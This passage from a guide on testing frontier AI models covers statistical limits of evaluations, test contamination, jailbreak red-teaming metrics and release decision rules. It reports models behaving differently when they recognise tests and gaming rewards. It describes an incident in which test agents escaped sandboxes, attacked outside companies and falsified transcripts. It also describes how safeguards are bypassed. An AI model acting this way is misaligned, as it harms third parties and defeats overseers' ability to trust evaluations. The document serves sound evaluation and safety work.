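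- Relevant information, such as the model's standing instructions, its training data and earlier test results.
- Enough time. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Enough staff, engineering support and computing power for long runs and repeats.

The developer must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. It must not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, which helps keep the questions out of the next model's training data.

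These requirements leave plenty of room for judgement. The 20 days are only an example, and Appendix 3 sets no minimum number of runs, so a team with excellent staff and access could still run too few tests to support its conclusion.

### How much a few runs can show

If a model fails all 10 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent. A model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), which is the usual cut-off for 95 per cent confidence. After 100 straight failures, the upper limit is about 3 per cent. For more than about 30 runs without a success, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of the upper limit.

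Ruling out rare behaviour therefore takes a huge number of runs. To show that a model oversteps in no more than 1 job in 180,000, the limit from the end of the previous section, a developer would need about 540,000 jobs without an overstep. The developer in that example runs 50,000 jobs a day, so 11 days of real use would be enough, but only if its staff could be sure of noticing every overstep.

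When a model succeeds in some runs, the interval has a lower and an upper end. These are exact 95 per cent intervals:

| Successes | Range of true success rates |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. These results do not show that the later version is better, because a gap at least this large would appear about 37 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally good. Testers would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent.

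The interval also matters when a developer compares a result with a capability threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, sets a cyber threshold at solving half of the challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. A model that solves 8 of 20 such challenges scores 40 per cent, but the interval runs from 19 to 64 per cent, which includes the threshold. With 80 successes in 200, it would run from about 33 to 47 per cent, and the developer could reasonably say that the model is below the threshold. A cautious developer compares the threshold with the upper end of the interval.

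These calculations assume the runs are independent. Ten runs on each of ten tasks provide less information than one run on each of 100 tasks, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. If the correlation between runs on the same task is 0.5, the 100 runs on ten tasks provide about as much information as 18 independent runs. Testers should also fix the number of runs beforehand, so that nobody can stop the test when the result looks convenient.

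### Test questions that leak

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into the training data, makes a model look more capable than it is in a capability test, which may cause a false alarm. In a test of refusals or honesty, contamination makes the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned the expected answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

For example, if 30 of 100 questions have leaked and the model answers all of those correctly but only half of the rest, it scores 65 per cent when its real ability is 50. Testers can detect this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. Keeping some questions private also helps, but the developer can still see them if evaluators run them on its servers, so the Code's rule on stored test data matters.

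A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, after better checks flagged solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. In the multi-agent version of the test, Anthropic blocked the pages with leaked answers and reran 11 suspect problems, and the model still solved 8. The score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent, but Anthropic had to read the records and repeat the runs to learn that the effect was so small.

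### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would because someone is watching, or worse because it treats the situation as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test records and 333 records of real use and asked which was which. Given one record of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time, and the weakest models would do so about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than its predecessors. These results measure how well models recognise tests when asked, and models may not consider the question otherwise.

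Some do raise it unprompted, and training can make this more common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that such reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run. Li and colleagues report that it rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its tests of cheating.

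Counting only the remarks in which a model says it suspects a test misses most cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs of suspicion. Anthropic found unspoken suspicion in 6.5 per cent of the model's turns and spoken suspicion in 1.1 per cent, so reading only the model's words would have caught about one in seven of the clear cases.

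A model can also keep acting on its suspicion that it is being tested after it stops mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real work. When they removed every detectable mention of testing from the main model's reasoning, it still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that the behaviour is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

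Researchers disagree on how much awareness of being tested affects the behaviour of ordinary models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that altering models' internal representation of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Both findings could be true, since what a model says is a poor guide to its internal state. Altering that state might also change other things that affect behaviour.

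When a model recognises that it is being tested, its measured rate of misbehaviour can be much too low. Suppose a model recognises 800 of 1,000 tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in 10 of the other 200. Its overall rate is 1 per cent, but its rate in the tests it did not recognise is 5 per cent. A developer should report the two groups separately, though they may also differ in other ways. It can also build tests from records of real work and compare the results with what its monitoring finds in actual use.

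Sometimes the right decision is to discard the result. Anthropic did not publish full results from one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said that it was being tested, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason. A developer that discards a result has less evidence that its model is safe, so it should not treat discarding the result as neutral.

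### Tests that cause harm

A good test of hacking ability gives a capable model good tools and few safeguards, which also makes the test dangerous. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with such a test. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a real software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. But agents found flaws in a shared internal service and used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, where they attacked Hugging Face.

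No one had told the agents to carry out the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Many already had the answers to their tasks but expected the program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

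Faults in the test contributed to the incident. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR says that some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Impossible tasks make a capability score too low, and here they also led persistent agents to look for other ways to succeed. Testers should check that tasks have solutions and give the model an acceptable way to stop.

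OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, although it improved them with hindsight. In late May, a team had also seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

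METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the test transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This figure is uncertain because METR had to use AI agents for much of its analysis. Testers should keep a separate log that the model cannot change.

Other organisations had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that a testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, and that two of the victims learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. AISI also had an incident in which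 agents acted against real people outside the scope of their task.

Testers have since tightened their rules:

- Less internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier models should train with no live internet connection. An open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asks organisations to keep models with hacking skills offline by default.
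- Several barriers. OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxes alone. It also cuts whole groups of computers off from the internet, and has its strongest models try to get out.
- Monitoring during the run, with the power to stop it. OpenAI requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
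- Disclosure of failures. The open letter asks organisations to record and publish them. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that AISI could resume most testing after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests.

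These precautions can make a test less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and a model that cannot look things up may do worse than it would when used by a criminal. Testers can recover some realism by putting copies of useful websites and software inside the sealed network. If the model still lacks something that an attacker would have, they should treat its score as a lower bound.

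## Red-teaming the safeguards and recording the findings

Once a developer assumes that a model could help an attacker, the case for releasing it depends on how hard its safeguards are to get past. Red-teamers measure this by attacking the version that customers will use. They look for bypasses, often called jailbreaks, which make the model give help it should refuse. The most serious kind is a general bypass, which works on most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker can keep asking questions until they have everything they need.

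### Who does the attacking

A developer's own experts can see which safeguard stopped each attempt, start work months before release and test a fix the same day. But they tend to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards, so they may overlook the same weaknesses.

Outside experts bring specialised knowledge, such as which details of an answer would matter to someone growing a virus. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists nine outside testers that worked with one developer, including SecureBio, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. None of them had continuous access for longer than three weeks before release, whereas an attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

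Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But no uniform rules exist, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that this leaves outside testers in an unequal relationship with the companies.

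Public competitions offer prizes to anyone who can break a model. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in a competition on the Arena, a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. Competitions are good at producing ideas that a small team would never have tried, but they are less good at judging harm, since most participants could not tell whether instructions for a nerve agent would work.

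In one such competition, the US standards agency NIST found that attacks that worked on robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A developer should therefore retry any bypass of its most robust model on all its others. It learns very little when a robust model resists attacks that have only worked on weaker ones.

Automated attackers can try thousands of attacks with little effort and repeat them exactly on every new version. They are best at finding known weaknesses that nobody has fixed and checking whether an update has brought back one that had been fixed.

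### Measures for release and measures for ranking

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models. Red-teamers use several measures, some of which are useful only for ranking.

| Measure | Value for a release decision | Value for ranking models |
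|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Low, unless the attempts resemble a real attacker's | High, if every model faces the same attacks |
| Expert hours to the first general bypass | High, because the developer can compare it with its scenario | Moderate, because it depends on the experts |
| Number of distinct bypasses | Low above zero, since an attacker needs only one | High, if the search was the same |
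| Quality of the harmful output | High | Moderate |
| Time to fix | High for a hosted service, none for published weights | Low |

Suppose the criminal group in the water-company scenario could spend 200 hours on the model. If red-teamers of similar skill find a general bypass in 40 hours, the safeguards are too weak for that scenario. The developer should record how skilled the red-teamers were and what they knew about the safeguards, because both affect how long it takes to find a bypass. Once somebody publishes a bypass, the figure is outdated, because anyone can then use the bypass in minutes.

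An attack success rate means little without a definition of an attempt. In a 2025 challenge, Gray Swan counted 4,389 successes in 64,844 submissions, or about 7 per cent. The models gave 606,345 replies, so the rate per reply was about 0.7 per cent. A submission counted as a success only if it worked in every test case, which made the rate lower than if one successful run had been enough.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, found that models ranked differently under single-message attacks than under attacks that continued over several messages. Average scores can hide a model's worst answers. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models several versions of each benchmark question. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when only the worst answer to each question counted. The worst answer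 is closer to what an attacker would get, because attackers can reword a request until it works.

Sometimes every model in a red-teaming exercise fails. According to Gray Swan, participants in a competition it ran with AISI repeatedly got every model to show every type of banned behaviour. Attack success rates could still rank the models, but even the top-ranked one had not held up against determined attackers.

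The number of distinct bypasses depends on how many attacks the red-teamers tried and how they distinguish one bypass from another. Two hundred bypasses may exploit the same weakness, which a single fix would remove. The quality of a bypass is harder to measure, because a model that stops refusing may still give a wrong answer. An expert has to judge whether the output would help an attacker more than a search engine would.

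The measured time to fix a bypass should start when somebody finds it. A developer that can fix a bypass in two days but hears about it after three months leaves the model exposed for more than three months. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a bypass once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

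### FAR.AI's leaderboard and minimal standard

FAR.AI's leaderboard counts general bypasses and estimates the cost of finding one. FAR.AI collected 67 attack components, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI tried the attacks on leading models from four companies.

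Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the field and counted an attack as a general bypass if it worked on at least 75 per cent of them.

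| Model | General bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | General bypasses among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits because the search found nothing. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the gap between the least and most robust models as more than a hundredfold. For Grok it is about 245-fold, but for Gemini only about 50-fold. The dollar figures are for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. All four companies have since released newer models.

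The expert was far more efficient than the program. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were general bypasses, compared with 6 per cent of the program's random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 2 per cent. Both approaches did best in the same fields, so a cheap automated search seems good enough to locate a weakness, although it can make the weakness look much less serious than it is.

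FAR.AI's automated graders probably missed some bypasses. Checked against human graders, they counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of real successes, rising to 33 per cent in biology. If that biology rate applied to every attack, even one that worked on every biological request would score only about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent mark. The rate must have varied between attacks, because ten biological bypasses of an older model, Grok 4.3, passed the mark. Still, FAR.AI's finding that Grok 4.5 had no general bypass in biology should be treated with some caution.

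The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply only to common, inexpensive attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These cost more but can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They also tested the models only in chat, without tools, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Some earlier research found that bypasses made a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

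The leaderboard has a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, a model should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these common attacks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber-attacks. FAR.AI says that passing does not make a model secure. Failing is much more informative, because other developers already stop these attacks with methods they have described publicly. A release committee could use the standard as a minimum requirement and pay for expert red-teaming only after a model passes.

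### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a newer public record launched in December 2026, covers many more models. It has reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan gathers attacks through the Arena, where it has held 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. Participants attack the models without knowing which is which. Gray Swan uses what it learns to build benchmarks and keeps the test items private.

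In the competitions, one attempt is one message from a user. The benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse give the chance of a break within one attempt, but they include attacks that take several messages, so an attempt there is presumably a whole conversation. The 2.8 per cent of messages that broke a model in the November competition is therefore not comparable with these benchmark results:

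| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The reward-hacking column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It provides no evidence about the model's weapons safeguards. Gray Swan (2026) said in its launch announcement that five OpenAI and Anthropic models had the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 per cent, so at least one of the five cheated more often than a Google model.

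Rates can also vary widely within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But Google did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A single safety ranking of companies would hide these differences.

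Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* it offers them findings to cite in the documents they publish with their models. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks and makes models that the tracker ranks. There is no obvious favouritism towards Nvidia, since its Nemotron did worst on prompt injection and was the easiest model to break in the November competition. But a company that needs the laboratories' business could still be reluctant to publish results that would embarrass them.

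Readers could judge this risk more easily if every evaluator disclosed how much of its income comes from people connected to the developers. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, does so in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue, and donations from those of OpenAI employees made up 6 per cent.

### From one attempt to a hundred

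The tracker's chemical results are for one attempt, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 attempts, this gives about 76 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra (p = 0.014) and 99.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon (p = 0.057). If attempts are fully correlated, a request that fails once will always fail, so extra attempts leave the chances at 1.4 and 5.7 per cent.

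The single-attempt figure can't show where a model falls between these extremes. Suppose each model always refuses nine-tenths of the harmful requests, whatever the attacker tries. To match the published rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to answer the remaining tenth 14 per cent of the time, and Gemini 4 Neon 57 per cent of the time. After 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request, the chance of success would be about 10 per cent for both models, so the fourfold difference in their single-attempt rates would have disappeared.

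A committee should therefore not approve GPT-6.2 Astra just because 1.4 per cent sounds low, or reject Gemini 4 Neon just because its figure is four times as high. The right response depends on how the failures are distributed. If attempts are independent, a patient attacker will probably get an answer, so the developer has to limit the number of attempts. Suspending an account after five attempts would reduce the chance of success to about 7 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 25 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, provided the attacker could not open another account. If the failures are concentrated in a few requests, the developer should find those requests and fix how the model responds to them.

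Testers can find out which case applies by making 100 attempts at each of, say, 50 requests and reporting the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Until someone has done this, it is safer to assume that repeated attempts help. According to iAfrica, the tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

The committee also needs to know whether an attack that succeeds once can be reused on other questions. A weapons project might need answers to 20 questions. If each attempt is independent, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts to get them all from GPT-6.2 Astra, or 350 from Gemini 4 Neon. Monitoring would have many chances to detect the attacker in either case. With a general bypass that works 75 per cent of the time, the attacker would need about 27 attempts.

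### When red-teamers find nothing

The strength of the evidence from a report of "no bypass found" depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a general bypass that would take experts 100 hours to find on average. If the bypass exists, the chance that experts search for t hours without finding it is roughly e^(−t/100). After 20 hours without success, the probability that the bypass exists is still about 45 per cent. After 300 hours, it falls to about 5 per cent. But 300 hours without success would be almost no evidence against a bypass that takes 5,000 hours to find on average.

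The usefulness of red-teaming hours also depends on who does the testing and how. A hundred hours from chemists who have never attacked a model, or from red-teamers who keep trying variations of one idea, may reveal less about the safeguards than ten hours from someone with a new approach.

Even a large search can leave many possible attacks untested. None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks was a general bypass of Claude Fable 5, so fewer than 0.3 per cent of such attacks would probably work. But FAR.AI's components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a share just under 0.3 per cent could still mean about 300,000 working attacks.

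A model's safeguards also face far more attempts to break them after release than before it. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* reports that OpenAI and outside testers spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. At least three groups of researchers claimed to have bypassed its safeguards within a day. If 100,000 people each spend ten minutes trying to break a new model, they spend more than 16,000 hours in total. Two of the groups obtained instructions for Molotov cocktails, which are far less dangerous than a biological weapon, so their success does not show that GPT-5's safeguards against mass-casualty weapons had failed.

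### A template for findings

A release committee needs to know how bad each bypass is and whether the fix worked. The template below has an invented example based on the water-company scenario.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reached | The scenario, what the model provided, and an expert's view of its quality | Instructions for stopping the pumps. A control engineer judged them usable with small corrections |
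| Attacker skill and time | Experience, special knowledge, hours and cost up to the first success | Tester with two years in security and no inside knowledge. 14 hours, $60 |
| Reproducibility | Success rate on new requests, from new accounts and by another person | 41 of 50 requests. A second tester repeated it in 30 minutes |
| Which safeguard failed | What each layer did, including any that worked | The model did not refuse and the output filter missed it. Monitoring raised an alert after 3 hours, but nobody read it |
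| Proposed fix | The change, how long it takes and what it costs legitimate users | Retrain the filter and assign staff to alerts. 6 days. Blocks 0.4% more legitimate requests |
| Retest result | The original bypass, and a new search by people who know about the fix | 0 of 50 requests. No new general bypass in 42 hours |

The first tester took 14 hours to bypass the safeguards, but a second person with the first tester's notes needed only 30 minutes. The 14-hour figure therefore overstates the protection, and the 30-minute figure would apply if the bypass became public.

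The field for failed safeguards should cover the whole product, including any smaller models behind it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* describes a 2025 NBC News test in which all 20 attempts against GPT-5 failed, while attempts against GPT-5-mini succeeded 49 per cent of the time. ChatGPT sometimes switched users to the smaller model when they reached a usage limit. A report on GPT-5 alone would have missed the weakness in GPT-5-mini, which retraining GPT-5 would not have fixed.

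A fix can make the product less useful. Widening the safety margin around the requests that classifiers block, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, also blocks more harmless requests. Testers should measure both how far safeguards prevent harmful answers and how far they still allow helpful ones, as Scale Labs' *Fortress* benchmark does. If a fix blocks too much legitimate work, the developer may come under pressure to reverse it after release.

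A retest should include a new search for bypasses as well as the original attack, because a filter may have been trained to block only that version. The new search should last about three times as long as the original took. If another equally easy bypass remained and took 14 hours to find on average, a 14-hour search would miss it about 37 per cent of the time, and a 42-hour search about 5 per cent.

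The committee's copy should leave out the attack itself. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and gave the companies an unredacted version before publication. Developers can do the same internally by giving each bypass a reference number and restricting the working version to the people who have to fix and retest it.

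## Deciding whether and how to release

Before a release committee meets, it should know what the model can do, how long its safeguards withstand attack, and how the model behaves when nobody asks it to misbehave. The committee then needs a rule for turning those results into a decision. If it writes the rule after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that allows the release.

### The rule in the Code of Practice

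The two measures in Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* cover how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1) and what the developer does next (Measure 4.2).

Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines risk tiers, levels of danger based on what a model can do. It may also consider other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the harm. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Tiers are required for the four risks that every signatory has to assess. For any other systemic risk, the developer can use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

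The developer must then explain why its tiers keep both each individual risk and the overall risk acceptable. Small risks add up. If a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per year from each of four independent risks, it has accepted a total chance of about 1 in 250 per year.

Under the Code, each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable and justifies that level to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Two signatories could therefore follow the same procedure, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions about release.

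When comparing test results with the tiers, the developer has to include a safety margin for improvements in the model after the test, weak elicitation, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. Using the upper end of the confidence interval isn't enough, because it allows only for chance variation in the test runs.

Measure 4.2 allows the developer to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must also strengthen the safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. The rule applies to development and use as well as to sale, so it covers models that only the developer's own staff use.

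### Turning an acceptable risk into a test requirement

"The safeguards must be robust" is a poor acceptance criterion, because almost any result could satisfy it. A better criterion is a test result derived by working back from an amount of harm.

In the earlier example, ten criminal groups each attack a water company five times a year. Without a model, they together succeed about once in ten years. With a model that helps them stop the pumps, they succeed about once a year. Suppose the developer decides its model may cause at most one extra successful attack in 40 years, or 0.025 a year. If every group had the model's help, there would be 0.9 extra successful attacks a year. To stay within the developer's limit, the safeguards can let through no more than about 2.8 per cent of the groups.

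Each group can spend 200 hours looking for a general bypass. A group's chance of success would stay below 2.8 per cent only if a bypass took about 7,100 hours to find on average. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, red-teamers would have to search for about 21,000 hours without finding one, roughly four times the red-teaming GPT-5 received before release.

The developer could shorten the required search by adding another safeguard. If monitoring reliably detected and shut out attackers after 20 hours, a search of about 2,100 hours that found nothing would be enough. But the developer would also have to test the monitoring, including whether an attacker could get around it by opening another account.

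The calculation assumes the groups do not share what they find. If one group publishes a bypass, all ten can use it, so the developer also needs a deadline for closing known bypasses.

The figure of 2.8 per cent is only rough, because the number of groups and their chances of success are guesses. The calculation is still useful because it gives the committee a definite requirement and shows that the 42-hour retest in the last section's template would fall far short of it.

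### Thresholds at three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework of their own, and the three differ in form.

| Company | Thresholds | Safeguards required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High and Critical | Before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group. The board can reverse the decision |
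| Anthropic (February 2026) | Include a doubling of the pace of its AI research | For that threshold, models that are harder to steal and full monitoring of AI development | The company |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for several risks | A safety case before wide release | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI defined before releasing GPT-6 Astra, has mattered most so far. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

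None of these frameworks exactly matches the Code. The Code requires tiers for manipulation, which OpenAI's three areas leave out. Google DeepMind has a level for manipulation but attaches no score to it, so the level is hard to call measurable. A developer can fill such gaps in the separate framework it gives the AI Office.

OpenAI's scale also has no level above Critical, which GPT-6 Astra reached in cybersecurity, whereas the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may need a higher level to test for. Without one, a successor could become much better at hacking and still get the same rating.

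All three frameworks also leave the decision with the company that wants to sell the model. Internal reviewers understand the model better than outsiders do, but their employer loses money if they block its release.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument that the risk from a particular model, released in a particular way, is acceptable. It connects test results to that conclusion through a series of claims, so that a reader who disagrees can identify which claim they think is wrong. Other industries where accidents are rare but severe, such as nuclear power, have long used safety cases.

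A safety case for the hosted model in the water-company example might rest on these claims:

1. The scenario covers the most likely attackers and the most harmful route. The evidence is the list of scenarios and the reasons for leaving others out.
2. With full help from the model, the groups would succeed about once a year. The evidence is the test on the copied control network, plus expert estimates.
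3. No more than 2.8 per cent of the groups would get that help. The evidence is the red-team search and a separate test of the monitoring.
4. The developer would close any published bypass before the groups could use it. The evidence is its record of past repairs.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If the second is wrong by a factor of ten because the testers used a poor harness, the argument fails even if the red-team result is excellent. A committee should therefore spend most of its time on the weakest claim. In this example that is probably the fourth, since the groups may see the bypass before the developer does.

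For less capable models, a safety case can argue that the model cannot do the harmful task even with good help. For stronger models, it has to argue that the safeguards will stop misuse and that the model will not cause harm on its own. Both claims are harder to establish, because the first depends on what attackers will try and the second on how the model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested.

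The Model Report that a signatory sends to the AI Office before release must contain much the same thing as a safety case, though the Code does not use that term. The report must give a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margins. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

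The most useful requirement may be that the developer describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the example, these could include a published bypass, a new tool that lets the model scan networks, or a monitoring failure. If one occurs, the developer knows it has to reopen the decision.

The people who write a safety case usually want the model to pass, and they can choose the favourable tests and describe the others briefly. One remedy is to give a second team access to the same data, pay it to write the strongest case against release, and give the committee both documents.

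### A decision table

The table below gives a starting point for misuse risks. A committee should apply it to each risk separately and follow the strictest result. Safeguards "hold" if they meet the acceptance criteria for the scenario.

| Capability result, including the safety margin | Safeguards hold against the general public | Safeguards hold only if users are vetted | Safeguards hold for neither group |
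|---|---|---|---|
| Below the tier | General release | General release | General release |
| Tier reached, or not ruled out | General release | Staged access | Internal use only |
| Highest tier reached | Staged access, then general release | Staged access, with no planned widening | Withhold |

In the top row, the model is too weak to help much, so the safeguards hardly matter. This is also the only row in which a developer could consider publishing the weights. The developer would first have to retrain the model as an attacker might and check that it still falls below the tier.

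In the other rows, general release means a hosted service. Staged access can work when the safeguards are too weak for the public, because vetting changes who is trying to break them. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 would try to misuse the model. There would be about 100 such people among 10 million public users, but only about a 1 per cent chance of even one among 1,000 users, and vetting should reduce that chance further. Stolen accounts would still be a risk.

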